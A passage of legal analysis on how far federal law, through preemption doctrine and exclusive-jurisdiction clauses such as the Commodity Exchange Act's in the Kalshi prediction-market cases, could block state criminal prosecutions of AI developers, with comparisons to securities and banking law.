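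In *Pennsylvania v. Nelson*, the Court gave three reasons for finding the state's sedition law preempted. First, Congress had passed a series of statutes on subversion, including registration duties for Communist organisations, that together left no room for state supplements. Second, the federal interest was dominant, because Congress had treated sedition as part of a world conspiracy against the nation. Third, local prosecutions could interfere with federal ones. Pennsylvania let private individuals start sedition cases, which they might do out of spite, and 42 states had sedition laws, some of them vague. Since 1939 the federal government had been asking local police to pass whatever they learned about subversion to the FBI and leave these cases to federal authorities. Such a request would probably carry less weight after *Garcia*.

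Under *Nelson*, states could still punish sabotage and violence. They could also prosecute an act that broke both federal and state law, provided the state offence did not intrude on federal jurisdiction. The Court's example was *Fox v. Ohio*, a nineteenth-century counterfeiting case in which the federal offence was making the money and the state offence was cheating the person who accepted it.

Pennsylvania also relied on a sentence in the federal criminal code providing that nothing in the code takes away state courts' jurisdiction under state law. The justices read it as a limit on the federal courts' exclusive power to try federal crimes that does not determine which state crimes survive. So if Congress put a new AI offence in the criminal code, that sentence would not protect a matching state offence from preemption.

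The Court struck down two more state crimes in *Arizona v. United States* (2012). Section 3 of Arizona's 2010 immigration law made it a state misdemeanour to break the federal rules that require foreigners to register and carry their papers. Arizona argued that the section had the same aim and standards as federal law. The Court replied that Congress had occupied the field of registration, as it had when Pennsylvania tried to run its own register in 1939, and that a state may not enter such a field even to help. It reasoned that otherwise every state could prosecute federal registration offences in cases where federal officials had decided not to. Arizona's penalties also differed, because the state ruled out probation and federal law allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arizona v. United States* (2012) concluded that states cannot avoid preemption in this area just by mirroring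 federal law.

Section 5(C), which had no federal counterpart, made it a crime for an unauthorised foreigner to apply for work, solicit it in public or do it, with a penalty of up to six months in jail. The 1986 act punishes employers, while workers mostly face civil consequences such as removal from the country. Congress had considered and rejected criminal penalties for workers, which a commission it set up had called "unnecessary and unworkable". Arizona could point out that the act's preemption clause covered only employers, but the Court held that ordinary conflict rules still applied to laws outside the clause, and that the state crime upset the balance Congress had struck.

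Of these precedents, the ruling on section 5(C) is probably the most useful to an AI developer. The FRONTIER Act would punish most breaches with civil penalties and reserve prison for people who wilfully defy an emergency order. If a state made it a crime to release a model without the outside audit that the bill requires, the developer could argue, even without relying on the bill's express preemption clause, that Congress had weighed the penalties and chosen fines. The argument would be stronger if the committee record showed that members had proposed prison terms and been voted down. It would not work against a fraud charge, because Congress has never decided that fraud should go unpunished.

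### A state copy that survived

A state crime can survive preemption even if it copies a federal rule. The defendants in *California v. Zook* ran a travel bureau that matched passengers with private drivers sharing the cost of a trip, often across state lines. Federal law required such drivers to hold a permit from the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the transport regulator, and a California statute made it a crime to sell rides with drivers who lacked one. The defendants admitted the sales, and their only defense was that the subject was for Congress to regulate. The Supreme Court restored the prosecution, even though California's penalties were heavier than the federal ones.

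The defendants had relied on Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's statement that once Congress takes a subject in hand, "coincidence is as ineffective as opposition". The *Zook* majority declined to treat this as a rule and considered matching laws one factor among several. The other factors favoured California. The commission had found that drivers abandoned passengers short of their destination, drove recklessly and worked without rest, and protecting residents from fraud and injury is among the oldest state powers. There was also little state law for the federal rule to displace, since only two of the twelve other cities where the commission had found the problem acute were in states that tried to regulate it. Seven years later, the Court quoted Holmes's sentence with approval in *Nelson*, probably because that case concerned national security, while *Zook* concerned road safety and petty fraud.

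One remark in *Zook* could weaken the states' case. The Court said the result might have differed if states had "variegated" laws on the subject before the federal rule, since Congress might then have wanted uniformity. California, New York and Illinois have already passed frontier safety laws, and other states have written their own rules for chatbots and hiring software. A company challenging an AI-specific state criminal law could cite these differences as evidence that Congress wanted a uniform rule.

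### Lying to a federal agency

*Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) is an obstacle to state fraud charges against a company that misleads a federal AI regulator. In that case, patients who said that bone screws in their spines had injured them sued a consultant who had helped the manufacturer get clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They alleged that the consultant had lied to the agency about what the screws were for, and that the screws would never have reached the market otherwise.

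The Supreme Court held that federal law displaced these claims. The presumption against preemption did not apply because dealings between a federal agency and a company it regulates are federal in character. The FDA had its own powers to investigate and punish fraud, and it needed to use them flexibly, since harsh treatment of every misstatement could keep useful devices from patients. State juries would have interfered with that judgment, and companies might have sent the agency large amounts of unnecessary documents to protect themselves. The Court distinguished claims based on older state duties, such as the duty to make a product with care, from the patients' claims against the consultant, which existed only because federal law required disclosure to the FDA.

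*Buckman* was a civil case, but the *Arizona* majority cited it in striking down the registration crime. The *Garcia* majority called the Kansas prosecutions very different from *Buckman*. Dean (2020), a lawyer who writes about drug and device litigation, notes that the *Garcia* dissenters drew on *Buckman* for the idea that a neutral statute can be preempted in a particular application.

So a state would probably lose if it charged a developer with telling the Commerce Department that a model had passed tests it had failed. The department is the party deceived, and federal law already makes false statements to it a crime. If the company told the same lie to its customers or investors, the state could prosecute that deception, as Ohio prosecuted the man who passed bad money. The false federal filing might help prove that the company knew the truth, unless Congress had restricted its use.

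A harder case would be a manslaughter charge that depended on proving the company had deceived the regulator by hiding test results to get a dangerous model released. Federal appeals courts divided over a civil version of this problem. Michigan shielded drug makers from injury suits over approved drugs unless they had deceived the FDA, and the courts disagreed about whether *Buckman* blocked patients from proving the deceit. The Supreme Court split four to four in *Warner-Lambert v. Kent* (2008), which left the disagreement unresolved. A careful prosecutor would prove that the company knew about the danger, without alleging that the regulator was deceived.

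### A working question for any state charge

Most of these cases can be sorted by whether the offence punishes conduct the state would condemn without the federal scheme or polices the scheme itself. Kansas would punish the use of a stolen identity whatever immigration law provided. Failing to carry a federal registration card and lying to the FDA to get a device cleared are possible only because federal law created the register and the clearance requirement. A person who clones a voice to rob a pensioner, or a firm that lies to customers about its chatbot, does something states punished long before anyone proposed an AI statute. Failing to file a federal safety report, however, is an offence only because of the federal scheme.

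The answer to that question is doubtful for *Zook*. California's crime depended entirely on a federal permit, which looked like policing the federal scheme, but it survived because California was using the permit as a convenient test for dangers it already had power to prevent. In 1941 the Court had upheld the state's own regulation of the same trade. It therefore helps to consider the harm an offence addresses as well as its wording, and a state that borrows a federal standard should be able to show what its law protected people from before it borrowed that standard.

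*Nelson* is a worse fit. Pennsylvania's sedition law did not depend on the Smith Act, and the justices accepted that states could enforce such laws when Congress had not occupied the field. The state still lost because the subject was national security. An AI company might argue that its most capable models are also a national security matter, and the use of export controls against Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 gives that argument some support. It might succeed against a state law that makes it a crime to let foreign governments obtain a model, but it would be far-fetched in a case about a customer's death.

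*Garcia* also shows that the answer can change with how a court describes the offence. The majority looked at the statute and the tax form, while Breyer's dissent looked at the case Kansas presented at trial. Suppose a state charges a developer with manslaughter, and its main evidence is that the company skipped a federally required test. The offence punishes a death, but the jury hears mostly about federal testing rules, and a judge who followed Breyer's method might find that the state was enforcing them. Under the majority's method the charge has a good chance of surviving preemption, but prosecutors would reduce the risk by proving carelessness through the company's own engineering standards and what its staff knew.

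Under the section 5(C) ruling, even a crime with deep roots in state law is at risk of preemption if it punishes conduct that Congress considered and deliberately left unpunished.

### Monsanto v. Durnell and the present Court

This reasoning does little to help a state when an express preemption clause covers its charge. *Monsanto v. Durnell*, the Roundup case, made this clearer in June 2026. The duty to warn customers does not come from federal pesticide law, so the claim would easily pass the working question. The express clause still defeated it, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports.

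The decision's main contribution is its holding that the Environmental Protection Agency's approval of a label itself creates binding federal "requirements". The law firm Dechert notes that the majority built on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, an earlier ruling about medical devices, and signalled that the same analysis would govern similar clauses for over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. If Congress copied that wording into an AI statute and gave an agency power to approve models, approval would protect developers in a way it otherwise would not. *Durnell* was a civil suit, though, and a homicide charge punishes a past death without ordering anyone to change a label. A court would have to decide whether a conviction imposes a "requirement" in the same sense.

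*Durnell* did not change how the Court treats state crimes that no preemption clause mentions. The law firm Wiley's alert, *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), describes the reasoning as an application of the pesticide statute's express clause, which seems right. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Court unanimously refused to let the federal government use the Supremacy Clause as a defence to tort suits that Congress had authorised under state law. That ruling concerned federal liability and does not affect *Garcia*.

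It is uncertain how much longer implied preemption will last. In *Garcia*, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wanted courts to stop asking whether a state law obstructs Congress's purposes and to look only for a direct conflict between the state and federal texts. The day after the decision, SCOTUSblog's *Divided court permits state identity-theft prosecution of noncitizens in the employment process* suggested that a solid majority might be ready to abandon implied preemption, at once or gradually. But by Dean's count, the four dissenters accepted the obstruction test, and so, judging by an earlier drug case, did Chief Justice John Roberts and Alito.

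The Court's membership has since become more favorable to the states on this issue. All five justices in the *Garcia* majority took part in *Durnell*, while only Roberts and Justice Sonia Sotomayor remained from the five in the *Arizona* majority. Thomas joined the *Durnell* majority, and Gorsuch joined Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent. Thomas's vote should concern state prosecutors, since a justice who distrusts unwritten purposes may still enforce a written clause strictly. An AI company would have a better chance before these justices if it could rely on an express preemption clause than if it could cite only the purposes of a federal scheme.

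## Derivatives: state prosecutions against exclusive federal jurisdiction

An exclusive-authority clause for AI would closely resemble one in the federal Commodity Exchange Act, which gives the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exclusive jurisdiction over trading in derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat next spring. In 2026 Arizona and Utah brought criminal charges against Kalshi, an exchange that the CFTC licenses, because it let their residents trade on the results of games and other events. Kalshi argues that only the CFTC may decide what a licensed exchange offers. Federal judges are divided on that defence, and the Supreme Court has several requests to settle the question.

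### The exclusive grant

In the early 1920s, Congress began regulating grain futures, which are agreements to buy or sell grain later at a price fixed now. The Commodity Exchange Act of 1936 left state regulation in place. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty* (2026) that this led to a patchwork of state rules. In 1974 Congress created the CFTC and gave it exclusive jurisdiction over futures trading. The congressional report on the final bill predicted that the 1974 act "would preempt the field insofar as futures regulation is concerned".

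The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 extended exclusive federal jurisdiction to swaps. Swaps began as private deals in which a company might exchange a variable interest rate for a fixed one, but the statutory definition is much wider and covers any contract for a payment that depends on whether, or to what extent, an event happens, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". A contract that protects a ski resort against a warm winter easily fits that definition. Most of the Kalshi litigation is about whether a contract on a hockey game does too.

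The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* explains that until 2000 an exchange needed the CFTC's approval to list a new futures contract and had to show that trading in it would not be contrary to the public interest. Now an exchange can certify for itself that a contract complies with the law. Kalshi obtained its licence in 2020 after a nine-month review, and in early 2025 it began listing sports contracts that it had certified itself. The CFTC can prohibit contracts on certain subjects, including gaming, but has not used that power against Kalshi's sports contracts. Kalshi's federal permission to list a contract on a particular game therefore consists of its own certification and the CFTC's decision not to object.

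The savings clause follows the grant and preserves the authority of other regulators "except as hereinabove provided". The Third Circuit majority and Judge Michael Liburdi in Arizona both read that exception to mean that states keep only the authority Congress did not give the CFTC. Judge Jane Roth, dissenting in the Third Circuit, thought the act's savings clauses were "fundamentally incompatible with complete field preemption". The majority's reading fits the words better. Under that reading, the clause doesn't preserve any state authority within the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction, so the dispute becomes where that jurisdiction ends.

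The next sentence of the act preserves the jurisdiction of state courts, which a prosecutor might hope includes criminal courts. The Third Circuit held that the sentence protects common-law suits and does not reduce the CFTC's power. In *Pennsylvania v. Nelson*, the Supreme Court read a similar sentence in the federal criminal code narrowly.

### What the act leaves to state prosecutors

Congress protected fraud prosecutions more directly. In 1978 it added a section, now 7 U.S.C. 13a-2, that allows state officials to sue in federal court over breaches of the Commodity Exchange Act. Paragraph 7 provides that nothing in the section stops them from going to state court under a state's "general civil or criminal antifraud statute". A state can therefore prosecute a broker who invents trades and pockets the money, but only if it uses a general theft or deception law. A specific state offence of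 defrauding futures customers would be harder to defend under this paragraph.

A defence lawyer could argue that paragraph 7 provides only that nothing "in this section" blocks such a case, and the exclusive grant is in a different section. On a strict reading, the paragraph only prevents anyone from arguing that the right to sue in federal court replaced the state's own remedies. But it would be pointless if the exclusive grant had already barred state fraud prosecutions. In the same year, a Senate committee rejected proposals to divide the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction because it feared duplicated and conflicting regulation. The sensible reading of the two decisions is that Congress wanted one regulator for the market and did not regard a fraud prosecution as regulating it.

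Under a later provision, 7 U.S.C. 16(e), state power depends on where a trade happens. Its first paragraph preserves all state statutes for transactions outside registered exchanges, and for people who should have registered with the CFTC but did not. A state can therefore bring any charge it has against an unlicensed telephone salesman who sells fictitious gold futures, including a charge of breaking its licensing law. The paragraph also preserves federal criminal prosecutions wherever the trade took place, but it has no equivalent provision for state prosecutions over trades on an exchange.

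For certain contracts that Congress excluded or exempted from most of the act, the second paragraph of 16(e) does override state laws that prohibit or regulate gaming or "bucket shops", firms that took bets on market prices without buying or selling anything. Banks that arranged private swaps had worried that a court might treat the deals as illegal wagers. Even for these contracts, Congress preserved "antifraud provisions of general applicability".

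Both sides in the Kalshi litigation can use 16(e). The Third Circuit read the first paragraph, which preserves state law only for trades outside licensed exchanges, to imply that states cannot reach trades on those exchanges. States can answer that the second paragraph overrides gambling laws by name for other contracts, so Congress knew how to do this and did not do it for licensed exchanges. Kalshi's best reply is that Congress needed an express override for the contracts in the second paragraph because they are largely outside the CFTC's jurisdiction, whereas the exclusive grant already covered the exchanges. That explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the grant displaces gambling laws, which is the point in dispute.

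### Fraud by brokers and interference with markets

Before Kalshi, courts mostly met the question in civil suits. The Eighth Circuit in *Kerr v. First Commodity Corp. of Boston* (1984) and the Eleventh Circuit in *Messer v. E.F. Hutton & Co.* (1988) let customers sue their brokers under state law for lying to them. In *FTC v. Ken Roberts Co.* (2001), the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Trade Commission continue investigating a company for deceptive advertising despite the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. The company sold courses on commodity trading, which is a different activity from trading futures.

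*American Agriculture Movement v. Board of Trade* (1992) limited the state claims that can be brought over futures trading. In July 1989 the Chicago Board of Trade, then the main grain exchange, ordered traders with very large positions in soybean futures to reduce them. Farmers who said the order had pushed down the price of their crop sued the exchange, in part under state common law. The Seventh Circuit held that federal law displaced the state claims. Its test was whether state law would "directly affect trading on or the operation of a futures market". Holding the exchange liable for an emergency order would have let a jury supervise the market, whereas making a dishonest broker repay a customer does not change how the market operates.

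Judges on opposite sides of the Kalshi dispute cite the same Seventh Circuit decision, which rejected field preemption but found a conflict. Judge Liburdi and the Third Circuit used its test to find that state gambling laws conflict with the federal scheme. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, quoted its statement that "Congress did not intend to preempt the field of futures trading". Both uses are accurate, but the Third Circuit had weaker support when it also listed the case among those favoring field preemption.

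The test applies fairly well to AI. Convicting a man who sold worthless "AI trading software" would not directly affect how anyone builds or releases a model, but convicting a developer for releasing a model that a federal agency had cleared would, and that is the kind of effect that worried the Seventh Circuit. A manslaughter charge falls between these cases, and much would depend on whether the prosecutor blamed the model's design or the company's failure to act on reports that users were in danger.

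### The charges in Arizona and Utah

In March 2026, Arizona charged Kalshi with twenty misdemeanours under its laws on gambling and election betting. The state allows betting on sports and other events but requires a licence, which comes with conditions such as keeping people with inside information out of the market. Operating without a licence is a crime, and Kalshi had none. In May, at the federal government's request, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona stopped the state from pursuing the case.

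Utah, whose constitution forbids every form of gambling, brought more serious charges. On October 28 its attorney general, Derek Brown, charged Kalshi and its founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara, with fourteen offences, thirteen of them felonies. An agent of Brown's office gathered the evidence by placing twelve bets worth $114 over two weeks, including one on a hockey game, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah files 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders* (2026). Twelve counts alleged that the defendants promoted online gambling, apparently one for each bet.

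Raymond's *Utah criminally charges Kalshi with promoting illegal gambling* (2026) reports that the CFTC had sued the day before to stop Utah from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. Brown answered that "being federally registered doesn't put a company above the law". He had some support from the federal courts. Kalshi had sued Utah in February, and in August a federal district judge rejected its argument that commodities law overrides the state's restrictions. Inquisitr's *Utah seeks to dismiss 14 gambling charges against Kalshi and its founders* (2026) adds that the Tenth Circuit declined to halt enforcement during Kalshi's appeal.

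When the judge in the CFTC's own case also declined to intervene immediately, Kalshi stopped trading in Utah. A day later the state moved to drop the charges, as The Salt Lake Tribune reported in *After Kalshi pulls out of Utah, state moves to drop criminal charges* (2026). Brown asked the court to dismiss the case without prejudice, which would let him refile it, and warned that he would do so if the company returned. His office is still seeking the company's Utah profits in a civil case.

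Kalshi's general counsel, Yaakov Roth, complained that "good faith jurisdictional disagreements should never be criminalized". His objection concerns prosecutors' judgment, because a mistaken belief that federal law allows something does not usually excuse a crime. The founders were due to be arraigned on December 4, so Kalshi withdrew before the state court hearing the criminal case had to rule on preemption. The charges still led a company with a serious preemption defence to leave the state while its appeal was pending. An AI company whose executives faced felony charges might also withdraw its product before a court had decided whether federal law preempted the charges.

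### Whether a sports contract is a swap

Exclusive federal jurisdiction protects Kalshi only if it covers Kalshi's contracts. New Jersey, which threatened Kalshi with enforcement in 2025 over bets on college sport, argued that the result of a game is not "joined or connected" with any financial instrument or measure. The Third Circuit ruled against the state 2–1 on April 6, 2026. The majority held that the statute requires only that an event be "associated" with a potential economic consequence, and that games have consequences for sponsors, advertisers, television networks and the towns that host them. In dissent, Judge Roth conceded that the contracts fit the definition on a plain reading, but objected to the result because they were "virtually indistinguishable" from the bets that online sportsbooks sell.

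A month later Judge Liburdi addressed two more of Arizona's arguments. Arizona said that the "event" was the game, not who won it. He replied that an outcome is something that happens, and that the statute also covers the "extent" of an occurrence, which suggests that how an event turns out matters as well as whether it takes place. Arizona also said that nobody needs to insure against a sports result. The judge replied that weather has no price of its own, yet federal regulators treat weather contracts as swaps because businesses lose money when the weather is unfavorable.

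The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading on August 28 in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026). Nevada's gaming regulators had ordered Kalshi to stop, and a district judge had first protected the company and then lifted the protection. Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for the appeals court that the broadest reading of "swap" might cover sports contracts "and thus preempt Nevada law". Gentry (2026), in *Ninth Circuit win for Nevada over Kalshi*, quotes him as adding that this "is not the best textual reading in context". In a companion case brought by the trading app Robinhood, the court also held that sports contracts are not transactions in "excluded commodities", another category of event that the act covers. It sent the question of election contracts back to the district court, as Meggesto (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Upholds State and Tribal Authority Over Sports-Related Event Contracts*.

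Arizona is in the Ninth Circuit, so the decision undercuts Judge Liburdi's order as it applies to sports contracts. He had expected an appeals court to review his ruling promptly. His reasoning on elections may last longer.

The Third Circuit's reading of the definition is the more natural one if the definition is taken alone. But if any event with economic effects can make a contract a swap, an ordinary sportsbook bet is a swap, and perhaps a lottery ticket is too, which would make the CFTC the main regulator of American gambling. The Third Circuit majority called such examples "far-fetched" and noted that Congress had authorised the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission to define the term further. In October 2026 the CFTC took up the problem in two rulemakings. According to VitalLaw's *CFTC*, the agency's position is that sportsbook wagers are not swaps but sports-related event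 contracts are. The definition's words about events and consequences offer little basis for this distinction, because both products can pay out on the same game. That makes the Ninth Circuit's narrower reading easier to defend.

### Whether exclusive jurisdiction displaces a state crime

Even if the contracts are swaps, judges must decide whether an agency's exclusive jurisdiction prevents a state from enforcing its criminal law. This is the part of the dispute that matters most for AI.

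The Third Circuit found both field and conflict preemption. New Jersey described the subject as sports gambling, which states have long regulated, but the majority described it as trading on a federally licensed exchange, where it found that Congress had left the states no room. It added that a state ban would bring back the patchwork of state rules that Congress had tried to remove. The savings clauses did not change the majority's conclusion, partly because the act, unlike some federal statutes, does not allow states to set stricter standards.

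Judge Liburdi reached the same conclusions but relied more heavily on the word "exclusive". He cited *Mississippi v. Louisiana* (1992) for the idea that exclusive jurisdiction necessarily denies jurisdiction to everyone else. That case was about which federal court could hear a dispute between two states, so it is weak support for displacing a state's criminal law. *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), which he also cited, is stronger support. Federal law gives an energy regulator exclusive authority over wholesale electricity sales between states, and the Supreme Court struck down a Maryland programme that in effect changed the price a power plant received for them.

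In April, the Sixth Circuit took a more sceptical view of the same provision in a case about Ohio's betting laws. The lawyer ElHachem (2026), in *Where The Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands*, reports that the judges called it an "unusual express-preemption provision" because it names the agency in charge but not the law that governs. Clauses written to displace state law generally use words such as "preempt" or "supersede". The act has such clauses for particular categories of state law, as well as several savings clauses. Both suggested to the judges that the exclusive grant does not displace all state regulation.

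They also doubted that anyone faced conflicting orders. The Sixth Circuit noted that other companies had complied with both sets of rules by geofencing, or blocking users by location. It accepted that this might be costly, but wrote that "expensive does not mean impossible". Judge Liburdi, by contrast, held that Kalshi would break a CFTC rule requiring exchanges to give their members impartial access if it shut out Arizona residents. ElHachem prefers the Arizona view because the access rule makes no exception for geography. That view is harder to hold after events in Utah, where Kalshi said it would geofence the state and Brown's office said that seven companies, including Kalshi, had agreed to leave. If the access rule forbade this, the CFTC would have to act against the exchanges it has been suing states to protect.

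States also rely on the CFTC's own Rule 40.11, which bars exchanges from listing contracts that involve gaming or activity "unlawful under any State or Federal law". Nevada's lawyers argued that a regulator that looks to state law cannot have displaced it, and Judge Nelson said at the hearing that nobody had given him a coherent reason why the rule did not prohibit these contracts. The exchanges replied that the rule is not a flat ban because it also sets up an approval process. Judge Liburdi found the argument irrelevant because, even if the CFTC was applying its rule badly, that would not give Arizona the power to apply it instead.

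The Ninth Circuit may be closer to the Third on preemption than the results suggest. In Nelson's sentence about the broadest reading, preemption of Nevada law follows directly once the contracts count as swaps. The Nevada Independent's *Federal appeals court allows Nevada to ban Kalshi and other prediction markets* quotes a Kalshi spokeswoman who claimed that the judges agreed with the Third Circuit that federal law prevents states from regulating trading on a licensed exchange. She was describing a defeat as favorably as she could, but Nelson's wording gives her some support. If she is right, the two courts agree that states cannot regulate within the CFTC's jurisdiction and disagree only about what falls within it.

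Some of the apparent disagreement also comes from the cases' different procedural stages. Kalshi had won in the New Jersey trial court, and the Third Circuit asked only whether it had a "reasonable chance" of success, which can be less than 50 percent. In Ohio, Kalshi had lost and needed a stronger case for the Sixth Circuit to protect it during an appeal. The Sixth Circuit thought the arguments were at best evenly balanced. None of these courts has issued a final judgment on the merits, and a full trial record could change some of their conclusions.

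### The circuit split and the Supreme Court

By November, three federal appeals courts had ruled, the third in September, and they had split two to one, with the Third and Ninth Circuits on opposite sides. That count excludes the Sixth Circuit's April order, which concerned only temporary relief, and the Tenth Circuit's refusal to halt enforcement in Utah. The law professor Vladeck (2026), in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*, described the split as growing and counted three petitions to the Supreme Court from two of the appeals court cases. He expects the justices to take up the question, possibly in their current term.

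New Jersey filed its petition in early September (Allyn, 2026, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*). Ohio then led 38 other states and the District of Columbia in asking the Court to accept it. *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that a Native American tribe and the National Football League joined the request. Losing states rarely have so many allies. New Jersey does because many of its allies run, tax or forbid gambling under laws that an adverse ruling would weaken.

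The CFTC has since finalised rules that explicitly put sports contracts under federal jurisdiction, and Kalshi has asked the Court to delay review because of them, according to The Information's *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case*. Delay would help the company, which could then rely on the rules in the lower courts. How much weight judges will give the rules is uncertain. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency merely because a statute is unclear. They still respect an express instruction from Congress for an agency to define a term, and the act contains one for "swap". But the agency cannot give the word a meaning the statute does not allow, and the Ninth Circuit's reasoning roughly implies that a definition covering sports contracts would do that.

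### Why the comparison with AI is imperfect

Arizona and Utah objected to the product itself. Neither state's gambling charges depend on proving that Kalshi deceived anyone, because the crime was offering the contract without a state licence or, in Utah, offering it at all. A comparable AI law would make it a crime to release a model that a federal agency allows, or to release one without a state permit.

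Most AI prosecutions would differ from Arizona's gambling case against Kalshi. A state can charge someone with cloning a voice to rob a pensioner without challenging the federal decision to allow voice software. In derivatives, section 13a-2(7) protects state prosecutions under general fraud laws, and it would apply even if Kalshi won completely. Judge Liburdi's injunction covers only Arizona's gambling laws, including its law on election bets. If Kalshi had told Arizona customers that their deposits were safe while spending them, the order would not have stopped the state from charging the company with fraud.

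This litigation offers no close parallel to a homicide prosecution. Futures trading rarely causes deaths, so Congress had no reason to mention homicide in the savings provisions, and courts have not had to decide whether a death caused by a regulated exchange falls within the CFTC's field. The Kalshi opinions therefore do not settle whether a manslaughter conviction would regulate an AI developer's product, although both sides could use the "directly affect" test from the soybean case to argue the question.

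Licensing is another difference. The Third Circuit confined the field to trading on exchanges that the CFTC licenses and supervises, and stressed that state law continues to govern trades elsewhere. A clause giving an agency exclusive authority over "AI systems" in general would have no such boundary. Judges might read the clause broadly because its words are broad, but they might also hesitate to let the word "exclusive" remove state power over software that runs in hospitals, cars and schools. If Congress required developers to obtain a federal licence for their models, the comparison with Kalshi would be much closer, and a licensed developer would be in a stronger position than an unlicensed one.

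### What a Supreme Court ruling would mean for an exclusive-authority clause

A decision for Kalshi would probably establish that "exclusive jurisdiction" can displace state criminal law without mentioning it. State offences specific to AI, such as skipping a safety test or releasing a model above a certain size, would then have little chance of surviving an exclusive-authority clause. A manslaughter charge based on training choices would be at serious risk of preemption. Fraud charges against users should survive, because the state would be punishing deceit rather than regulating AI systems, a distinction *Kansas v. Garcia* supports. But the states would have to rely on inference, because the specimen clause has no savings clause. In derivatives, Congress did not add a savings clause for fraud until four years after it granted exclusive jurisdiction.

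A state victory on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would be of limited help to states prosecuting AI harms. Nevada won because, in that court's view, a bet on a game is not a swap. A company whose chatbot had harmed a customer could easily show that the chatbot is an AI system, and bills in Congress define the term broadly. If Congress let a federal agency refine the definition, the agency could also expand its exclusive jurisdiction by rule, as the CFTC has tried to do with sports contracts. A state would then do better to argue that its charge concerned a person's conduct than to dispute whether the software was AI.

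The Sixth Circuit's reasoning would help states far more if the Supreme Court adopted it. Like the Commodity Exchange Act, an AI statute with an exclusive-authority clause would name an agency without saying which laws the clause displaces, so a court could conclude that Congress had only decided which federal agency was in charge. States could not use the whole argument, however, because part of it rests on savings clauses that an AI statute might lack, and on express preemption provisions elsewhere in the Commodity Exchange Act that make its exclusive grant look narrow by comparison.

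Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by adding a sentence modelled on 13a-2(7), with two changes. First, it should say that nothing "in this Act" prevents a state prosecution, because "in this section" invites the objection that the exclusive grant of jurisdiction is in another section. Second, it should cover general criminal laws as well as antifraud statutes, or a court might infer that Congress had chosen to preserve fraud charges but not homicide charges.

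## Securities and national banks: what Congress left to the states

Congress granted exclusive jurisdiction over derivatives in 1974 but did not protect state fraud prosecutions until 1978. For securities, it addressed both matters in a single section of the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996, which ended the states' power to vet many offerings of shares and bonds but kept their power to act against fraud. The older banking statutes are less clear, and courts and the federal bank regulator have spent more than a century working out which state criminal laws bind the officers of federally chartered banks.

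### The 1996 bargain on securities

States regulated the sale of securities before the federal government did. Under their "blue sky" laws, a company had to register an offering with a state official before selling it, and in some states the official could refuse an offering he thought unfair to investors. The federal Securities Act of 1933 left these laws in place. According to the historical notes in the U.S. Code, the Act originally provided that nothing in it affected a state securities commission's jurisdiction "over any security or any person".

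The 1996 act replaced that sentence with a list of things states may no longer do to "covered" securities, which include mutual fund shares and shares traded on the main stock exchanges. A state may not require the issuer to register them, limit the use of an offering document the issuer prepared, such as a prospectus, or block a sale because it thinks the investment is poor.

The savings clause preserves the power of a state's securities commission, or an office that does the same job, to "investigate and bring enforcement actions" under state law over fraud or deceit, and over unlawful conduct by a broker. In 2012 Congress let small investors buy shares through crowdfunding websites, and the clause now also covers unlawful conduct by the companies that run those sites.

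In 1996, Congress replaced a broad savings clause in securities law with a narrower one. It had restricted the states more over grain warehouses, where it replaced a broad savings clause with a grant of exclusive federal authority.

Two years later Congress barred most class actions in which investors relied on state law to allege fraud in covered securities. It again made an exception for state officials, preserving their enforcement actions without limiting them to fraud. Congress evidently trusted public officials more than private lawyers to use state fraud law. It could draw the same line in an AI statute by barring damages suits and leaving prosecutions alone.

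### The Martin Act

New York's Martin Act of 1921 is the best example of the authority the savings clause leaves to states. It makes the attorney general the state's securities regulator, with power to subpoena witnesses, sue for injunctions and prosecute. New York courts interpret its ban on deception in the sale of securities and commodities to cover more than fraud usually does. The state does not have to prove intent to deceive in civil or misdemeanour cases.

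The misdemeanour carries up to a year in jail. The felony carries up to four years in prison and does require intent. A prosecutor can prove the felony by showing that the defendant deliberately lied to sell a security and obtained more than $250 that way, or ran a continuing scheme to cheat ten or more people.

District attorneys use the act too. In 2014 Manhattan's district attorney charged former leaders of Dewey & LeBoeuf, a large law firm that had sold $150 million of bonds to investors before it collapsed. A jury convicted the firm's former finance chief in 2017.

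An AI company that raised money by describing safety tests it had never run could face a Martin Act charge today. The AI bills now before Congress would probably not preempt that charge, because the act applies to anyone who sells a security, regardless of what the company makes.

### Fraud cases that set disclosure rules

Fraud law punishes misleading omissions as well as lies, so defendants can object that a state barred from dictating what goes into a prospectus could get the same result by suing the seller for leaving something out. In 2007, two panels of the California Courts of Appeal rejected that objection in civil suits over "shelf-space" agreements, under which a mutual fund company pays brokers extra to promote its funds.

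*Capital Research & Management Co. v. Brown*, a 2007 California Court of Appeal decision, concerned American Funds, a family of 29 funds holding about $600 billion. The funds' distributor made extra payments to about 100 of the brokerage firms that sold the most shares. The funds' offering documents mentioned these payments in general terms. California's attorney general alleged that unwritten agreements gave the brokers cash and trading business in return for access to their sales staff, and that investors could not have learned this from the documents. He sued the distributor and the funds' investment adviser, but not the funds. The companies argued that he was really challenging the adequacy of a document that federal law controls.

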